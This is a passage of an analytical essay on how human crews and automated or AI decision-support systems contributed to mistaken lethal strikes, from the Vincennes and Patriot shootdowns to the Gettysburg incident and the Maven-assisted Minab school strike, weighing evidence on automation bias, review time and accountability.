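When the critics compared strikes with strikes over the same period, 2014 to 2016, the rate of civilian casualties was 33% higher in Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft predominated. They add that crewed aircraft caused most of the civilian casualties from air attacks in Afghanistan in those years, although drones flew most of the missions. But many drone missions are only for surveillance, so the Afghan figures don't give a rate per attack. The critics' main comparison has the same weakness as the one they criticise, because it compares different wars.

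This evidence makes it unlikely that drones are ten times as dangerous in general, but it does not refute Lewis's result for 2010 and 2011, which compared aircraft within one war. Strawser's argument for drones depends on careful surveillance, which evidently did not protect civilians reliably in Afghanistan during that period, though it may have protected them better later.

### How far an investigation can go

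Investigations are a good way to trace what people knew at a particular time. The chat messages from Florida show that somebody had reported children more than three hours before the Uruzgan strike, and hindsight could not have influenced what they wrote. Interviews afterwards are less reliable. The AC-130's commander told McHale that, without the intercepts, he would not have considered the vehicles a threat because they were so far from the troops. But in the radio transcript, his crew seems keen to attack.

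Hindsight also affects the investigators. They know that the figure beside the car was a child, and they can replay the two minutes before launch repeatedly. Said acknowledged that what is clear now was less clear at the time. A blind review like the one described earlier would be fairer, especially if it mixed mistaken and correct strikes and showed each recording only once, at normal speed.

Gaps in the record also limit these investigations. The ground commander in Uruzgan insisted he had told Kandahar of his decision to attack between 8:20 and 8:30. The day officer there said he would have stopped the strike if he had heard about it. McHale's team could not settle the matter because the surviving log of the commander's reports before the strike ended at 6:50.

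Investigators also belong to institutions with reputations to protect. McHale, an Army general, harshly criticised an Air Force drone crew, and the Air Force then defended its pilot. These institutional interests don't make McHale wrong, and he also severely criticised Army officers, but they are a reason to prefer the transcripts to anyone's summary.

Bias in the selection of cases is harder to correct. A strike usually receives a full investigation because it went wrong and somebody found out. In Kabul, the military first described the attack as a success and changed its account after journalists disproved it. Mistakes in remote places with no reporters may never be recorded. Correct strikes rarely receive the same scrutiny, so nobody can tell which behaviours occur only in failures. If crews had strong expectations before nine out of ten mistaken strikes, but also before nine out of ten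 correct ones, expectation would not help predict which strikes will go wrong.

Studying many incidents together solves part of this problem. Lewis writes that between 2006 and 2009 the military in Afghanistan repeatedly investigated an incident, changed its guidance and then made similar mistakes. He credits the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which examined several years of incidents, with ending that cycle, though he worked on the study himself. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), warns that some data were of mixed quality and some did not exist. Even a study of every known casualty leaves out the strikes that harmed nobody. Holder recommends that states also publish transcripts of operations without apparent problems. These would show how often a drone crew overrules its analysts and turns out to be right.

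## Investigations of air-defence crews that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

Air-defence crews usually have less visual information and less time than drone crews. They see an aircraft only as a symbol on a screen and may have just seconds to decide whether it is about to attack them. But their computers keep good records. After the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, investigators used the ship's data tapes to work out what the consoles had displayed and which buttons the operators had pressed, and could then compare the displays with what the crew had reported.

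### The Vincennes and Flight 655

The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. On the morning of 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The plane, bound for Dubai with about 290 people on board, flew towards the ship.

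The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and his superiors' comments. Within minutes, the crew's beliefs no longer matched the recorded data.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded data | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Unknown aircraft, assumed hostile |
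| 6:50 | About 40 miles away | An F-14 fighter |
| 6:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | An F-14 ignoring warnings |
| 6:54:05, captain turns the firing key | 9 miles away, still climbing, at about 13,000 feet | An F-14 diving towards the ship |
| 6:54:43, missiles hit | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | |

The F-14 label came from a single IFF reading. Flight 655 was sending a code in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. An operator's equipment also briefly registered a code in Mode II, a military mode, and American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The reading did not recur, and its source is uncertain. The operator had set the equipment to query aircraft at the distance of Bandar Abbas, and this setting must be adjusted by hand to follow a moving target. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the code may have come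 from a military plane on the ground. If so, the operator attributed a real code to the wrong aircraft, much as the coordinates used in the Kandahar accident were real but gave the controller's own position.

The mistake about height is harder to explain. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the plane was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the best explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story misperceives whatever does not fit it. The petty officer feared that the gunboats would distract the captain from the aircraft, so he repeated his warnings at every gap on the internal voice circuit, and by the end he was shouting. Three other crew members also thought the plane was descending, though they may have got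 the idea from him.

The captain's adviser on air threats had the aircraft's correct height on his console but did not check it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable. Captain Will Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not show an aircraft's height in real time. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat, which left that officer's usual post to someone less experienced. In Crist's view, this removed a check on the reports.

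Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correct information would have changed Rogers's decision. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have assumed the unidentified aircraft was hostile, and that a plane at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist thought the reports of a dive might have been pivotal.

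Crist's view is more convincing. Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles. When the plane reached that distance he already believed it was an F-14, but he waited because the ship had detected no military radar signals from it. Over the next minute and a half the plane came closer and the crew began to report a dive. The petty officer estimated the plane's altitude at 11,000 feet and its descent at 1,000 feet per mile, a dive that would have ended close to the ship. Still, the shrinking distance alone might have led Rogers to fire.

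Crowe's argument also shows how much the starting assumption mattered. Under local orders, ships had to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, a rule that Crist then had changed. Crowe considered it suspicious that the plane was 27 minutes late and three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The Vincennes broadcast five of its nine warnings on a military frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor. The crew also had reason to fear waiting too long, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors.

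### Did Aegis identify the airliner correctly?

Aegis accurately tracked the plane climbing after take-off, but it did not identify the plane as civilian. CSET is therefore only partly right in writing that the system worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, and that the crew failed to recognise this. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft"; people had to make that judgement. The Mode III code and the plane's position in an air corridor both fitted an airliner, but fighters can also send Mode III codes, and air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. The only aircraft type in the system was "F-14", which the crew had entered.

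The crew of the Vincennes never received a correct identification that they could have rejected. They overlooked correct measurements of height but accepted a doubtful IFF reading from the same ship's equipment. This matters because CSET uses the case to show that people whose training makes them sceptical of machines may fail to trust a correct one.

The ship's crew had reported to their headquarters that the plane was descending. The tapes later contradicted this, but the false account reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first announced that the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and was outside its air corridor.

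Crowe recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that designers separate vital information from the rest. Crist proposed tests of how stress and overload affect crews. Senior officers found no culpable conduct on board. A covering memorandum in another copy of the report, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), also withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

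### Patriot's automatic mode

The crew of the Vincennes had to identify the aircraft themselves, but the US Army's Patriot missile system can do this automatically. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot identifies threats and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is called on-the-loop control.

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted the software from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operates lower down, among allied jets and airliners. When the Army introduced it in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

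In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews needed automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time to control each interception by hand. Patriot's apparent success made the Army confident, although Hawley heard of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the risks of automatic mode. He says his conversations with the people who developed Patriot and its training achieved nothing.

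During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Three airmen died. Friendly aircraft made up 18% of the targets engaged, but the risk to any one friendly flight was far lower because many more flew past Patriot units safely.

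Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew therefore believed a missile was heading for a radar like their own. They had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, which the rules allowed in self-defence. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the wrong target. This probably refers to the Tornado, since Hawley describes the F/A-18 engagement as automatic. If so, human approval made no difference, because the person had a wrong label and almost no time to look for other evidence.

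### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired, so they kept the system in automatic mode but told units to put their launchers on standby. The software could then select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but the software had already selected a target and needed only a ready launcher, so the first one that became ready fired immediately. Hawley says that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant in the rush.

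The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the ballistic missile should have been, but there was an F/A-18 there and no missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit. In his slightly different earlier account, from 2007, the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The later account is more detailed. If it is right, a closer look at the F/A-18's track would not have helped, because nobody was making a decision about the F/A-18.

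The standby arrangement failed because the director could start an attack unintentionally, through an action that normally means getting ready. A real second check would have required a person to approve that particular target. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

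### Why the crews trusted Patriot

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, like Bainbridge, thinks that people are bad at monitoring for long periods, but inattention explains little about the shooting down of the F/A-18, because the tactical director noticed the alert and reacted to it.

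Hawley puts more weight on decisions the Army made before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it did not reach training courses. The Army encouraged crews to trust the system "without question". Instructors drilled them in routines and gave them few confusing cases to practise on. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if someone at the console has the authority to stop it.

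Much of Hawley's account is persuasive because he wrote his warning 11 years before the accidents. A technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But this story comes from Hawley himself, and the laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. He also admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors much better than their number or timing.

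His diagnosis of automation bias fits the Army better than the individual crews. The Army had test results that showed the system's faults, and it still encouraged crews to trust it. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a wrong label, had not been warned that such labels could be wrong, and had under ten seconds to decide. Participants in the laboratory experiments could compare the machine's advice with an aircraft's shape or with their own memory. It is less clear what this crew could have checked the label against, so its reliance on Patriot may not have been a bias.

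### Changes to Patriot, and the case for automation

The US Air Force's first remedy after the F/A-18 was lost was to bar Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to seek approval when a ballistic missile is incoming, so in Hawley's view this removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

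The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews how to query the system about its labels. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at battalion headquarters that would take over engagement decisions from the two people in a van.

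Hawley reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in a 2006 field test. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test was a poor guide to whether the new centre and software could work. By 2017, Patriot training was still not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

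Hawley nevertheless supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack. As an invented example, suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a person needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One operator could approve only six shots, and the other 14 missiles would get through. An operator who distrusts the system and checks every target could therefore cause many deaths.

His conditions are that crews learn from experience when to trust the system, that they train on hard cases, and that developers test it with operators while they can still change the design. These conditions are sensible, but they do not remove the problem. Restricting automatic mode to ballistic missiles would not remove it either, because the batteries that destroyed the F/A-18 were already in a mode for ballistic missiles and their software had wrongly identified one. Requiring a second radar to confirm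 the track might have exposed the error without slowing the response much, provided that the same interference did not affect both radars.

### The Gettysburg's two missiles

The Navy gives people a larger part in identifying aircraft. CSET describes several sailors working on each contact, even when Aegis can identify aircraft automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but also told crews that if time was short and they could not get the correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That advice is dangerous if the fault is on the ship, because friendly aircraft will fail the test too.

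Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was directing air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen the previous evening, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two men in the first jet ejected and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

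In December 2025, the Navy released its 152-page investigation with many passages blacked out. TWZ and Air Force Times describe problems with almost every source the crew could have used to tell whose aircraft these were.

| Source of information | Problem |
|---|---|
| IFF | Repeated intermittent failures, which the sailors on watch did not know about |
| Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions | Poor performance for weeks, and an outage of about three hours that evening |
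| The ship's own radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the missiles were fired |
| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its radar |

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch in the ship's combat information centre had changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators had not heard about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unknown contact seemed likely to be hostile. They mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

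A missing IFF reply is strong evidence only if the equipment works. Suppose that a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile, and that enemy missiles never reply. (These numbers, too, are invented.) If 95% of friendly jets get a reply through, a contact that sends none has a

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

probability of being hostile. If a fault lets only 30% of friendly replies through, the probability is

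0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 59%.

The operators would see the same symbol in both cases, so they could not know how reliable it was unless someone told them about the fault.

The investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong, given everything available to the crew. They found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly. The published version does not make clear what all those data were or how many seconds he had to consider them, so outsiders can't fully check that judgement.

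The crew was also slow to respond to the mistake. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Both missiles had already been fired by then, but a longer attack could have destroyed more aircraft.

### Blame and repairs

Investigators criticised the captain most heavily. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This overreliance arose partly because nobody had told the crew what others already knew about the faults. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and inexperience.

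The ships had also practised little together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and did not help plan the attack on the Houthis. Its captain was surprised to learn that jets from that attack had new orders to defend the ships, and he called his superiors to object. A crew that had worked with the carrier for longer might have known that some of its jets were still in the air.

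U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to little joint training, weak challenges from the crew and poor cohesion. This official summary leaves out the equipment faults, which is a serious flaw. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was present "across the board", not just on cruisers.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults and has started 15 training initiatives. It also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to build lessons from accidents into training. It is unconfirmed whether these measures have made the system reliable in combat, and a senior official said he could not be fully confident that the Navy had dealt with everything. The simplest lesson, which is inexpensive to apply, is that operators coming on watch need to be told which instruments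 are broken, and that the display should distinguish a failed IFF system from an aircraft that does not reply.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Air-defence crews depend on symbols, but a fighter pilot can sometimes look at the other aircraft. That may not have helped on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, but it did not name the weapon.

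Suspicion over the downing of three American F-15Es soon moved from ground missile batteries to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report based on three people familiar with the initial findings. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former American fighter pilot thought the crews' survival pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. He explained that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by eye. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' IFF was on.

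A video that appears to show one of the attacks suggests the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see the target. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) says the footage, if genuine, would point to a deliberate attack. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes that explanation as possible but hard to believe.

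Short range is weak evidence of intent, because pilots do misidentify aircraft they can see. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. The Kuwaiti forces also had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before and the country was under missile and drone attack that morning. But an F-15E does not look much like a drone, and shooting down three of them is harder to explain as a single hasty mistake.

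No investigation findings on the Kuwaiti case appear to have been published by early December 2026. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still relied on unnamed sources to describe it as Kuwaiti friendly fire. A loss on 4 December may allow a better comparison. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. This is Central Command's preliminary finding, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

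### Over-trust, misreading and faulty pictures

The Vincennes shootdown is the clearest case of people misreading correct data. The petty officer misperceived the displayed altitude, and the adviser did not look at it. The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because nobody weighed that figure against another source and rejected it. Over-trust also played a part, since the crew based their belief that the aircraft was an F-14 on one brief IFF reading.

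Both Patriot accidents began with a faulty picture that the Army had taught its crews to trust. In the F/A-18 case, the director also misunderstood what the machine would do next, and even complete scepticism about the target's label would not have corrected that. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their picture was incomplete. If the investigators are right about the other data, the crew also missed evidence that could have made up for the gaps. The Kuwaiti case cannot be classified until investigators establish what the pilot saw and intended.

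The right remedy depends on which failure occurred. A large arrow showing that Flight 655 was climbing might have saved it, but a larger label on the Tornado would only have made a wrong classification more prominent. Telling crews to distrust their displays might have helped the Patriot units if they had another source to consult. On the Vincennes it could have made things worse, because the adviser already trusted what his colleagues said more than the numbers on his display.

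## AI targeting systems in the wars in Gaza and Iran

Air-defence crews have to decide quickly because a missile may be heading towards them, but an army that wants to bomb a building can usually wait, look at newer pictures or ask somebody who knows the area. In Gaza and Iran, though, software proposed targets so quickly that the people reviewing them may have had little time for each one. Such software is called a decision-support system because it gathers and ranks information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person.

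### What Maven shows and who approves

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Military Times reports that these inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals.

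*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an earlier version. Algorithms search the images and highlight objects that may be military, which intelligence analysts then review. A map shows the targets and friendly forces. When someone chooses a target, the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval and then to a firing unit. Analysts later store damage assessments in the same system.

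In the Iran campaign, Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds that Maven helped choose the weapons. American procedure is human-in-the-loop: legal advisers review each target and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

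Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, but accounts of its role differ. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. According to The New York Times (2026), it did not directly create targets but helped intelligence officers to identify points of interest. The difference matters for the legal review because a lawyer who receives a drafted justification does not have to form a judgement before reading it. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to encourage people to form their own judgement first.

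Military Times also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also describe a different task from checking a building's use, because software can recognise a building without any information about who is inside.

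### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is Probasco's report that about 20 staff in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison is between the output of one cell in an exercise and another in a war. The corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco does not give the number of targets each cell handled or define "performance", although she notes that the general in charge judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. She does not compare how often the two cells chose the wrong target or how many civilians they put at risk. The exercises could hardly have measured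 that, because there was no risk that a practice target would turn out to be a school or other civilian site.

The two headcounts may also not cover the same jobs. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and other people collect the intelligence and maintain the databases. Maven may well save a great deal of work inside the cell while still requiring as much work outside it as before.

Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. A single commander who had to confirm them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Many dismissals may be easy, but that is too little time to read a file.

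### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used two systems of its own in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender lists people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The officers said that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.

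The army denied this, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the army has not published its review records.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The length of the list did not require such haste. Reviewing 37,000 names for five minutes each would take about 3,080 hours, or about eight eight-hour shifts for 50 officers.

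Later reporting focused less on the operators' haste than on the limits commanders had set. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. Abraham's sources had earlier said that when commanders widened the definition of a militant, Lavender produced more names, including those of police officers and civil defence workers.

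These thresholds probably did more harm than the 20-second reviews. An officer who spent an hour confirming that a man belonged to Hamas could still approve a strike expected to kill 20 of the man's neighbours. A careful reviewer could remove people the software had misidentified, but not people who fitted a definition that was too broad.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and more than two dozen other people, all anonymous.

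The school's land had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and American records still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a wall had cut the school off from the base since 2015, and that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

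An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database, MIDB. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

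According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because images taken in 2019 should have shown the football pitch and the painted walls. Either the officials' images were older or poorer than reported, or the images did show the school and the officials mistook it for a base. That mistake would resemble the Uruzgan crew's, and newer images might not have prevented it.

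In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. It recommended the Minab site for the first day, and confidence in the old classification stayed high at every stage of human review.

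A team that specialises in preventing civilian harm might have questioned the target, but none reviewed the site because of staff shortages and a decision to keep these teams out of planning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, so they would have had a fair chance of finding a school with a website, though the officials did not say they certainly would have.

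Some people at Centcom expected Maven to point out stale or contradictory intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. On this account, reviewers treated the lack of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked the file.

### What the UN investigators found

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Its experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out a missile aimed at the nearby base that missed. It also weakens a Ukrainian drone maker's explanation to Military Times that the main problem was how close the school stood to a military site. The US State Department rejected the report and called the council biased.

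The UN mission went beyond a finding of negligence. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account of reviewers who were sure they had a military target. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts could both be true if a senior officer knew that many files were old while a reviewer felt certain about this one.

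Sources also disagree about what the Americans thought they were attacking. Bloomberg's sources describe an old classification of the site as an IRGC facility. The UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and failed to verify it adequately. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. If the mission is right about this intelligence, planners had new information about the site and so a new reason to examine it, which would make the failure worse than forgetting to update a database.

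The number of dead is now much better established than the cause.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early reports | 168 to 175 | Most |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |

The monitoring group Airwars (2026) identified all 157 by name, and every child on its list was 13 or younger. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old foetus. The UN figures come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Gulf News reports that the mission counted at least 178 deaths from two strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which would leave 156 for Minab.

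In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who objected that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed the toll. Airwars' list largely resolves that objection. Many of its sources are Iranian news outlets, but they include interviews with relatives who describe how they recognised a particular child.

### How long could a reviewer look?

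One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the list would have about 29 minutes for each target, or about 14 minutes if they each worked a 12-hour shift.

Those figures assume that each target is reviewed only once. If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander's deputy must each review it in turn, and the 20 people are divided evenly among the five jobs, each reviewer has less than six minutes per target. A single commander who approves every strike has 86 seconds, however many people work on the files beforehand. The cuts at Centcom also reduced the time available to consider civilian harm. A civilian-harm team of ten working round the clock could have spent 14 minutes on each target, while one person could have spent 86 seconds.

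Nobody had to review the whole list on the day of the attack, which changes the calculation. Israel's army said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. If the true figure was 5,000 hours, that would be five hours for each of 1,000 targets, or about 34 minutes for each of the roughly 8,900 targets the two forces had hit by 11 March, though they presumably found some of those after the war began. A former defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if this target was not already on a list.

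Preparation therefore gives reviewers far more time than 86 seconds, but the work goes out of date. An hour an analyst spent on the Minab site in 2012 was no help in 2026, and may have done harm by making the file look thorough. According to three people who know the vetting process, older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. The date of the last check could matter more than the total time spent on the target.

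Even with only days to prepare, Centcom could probably have rechecked every first-day target. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image and a public map takes 15 minutes (a guess), 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or 12 and a half hours each for 20 people. Time pressure helps to explain why nobody rechecked them all.

The 86-second figure is a better guide to targets that appear during the fighting, which militaries have not had years to prepare. American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figures.

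### Who or what failed?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation list over-reliance on AI as one of several causes of the error. In March, other officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it probably reflected a common human mistake. According to Military Times, former officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame for feeding Maven outdated data. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also points to outdated data and says a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

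A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

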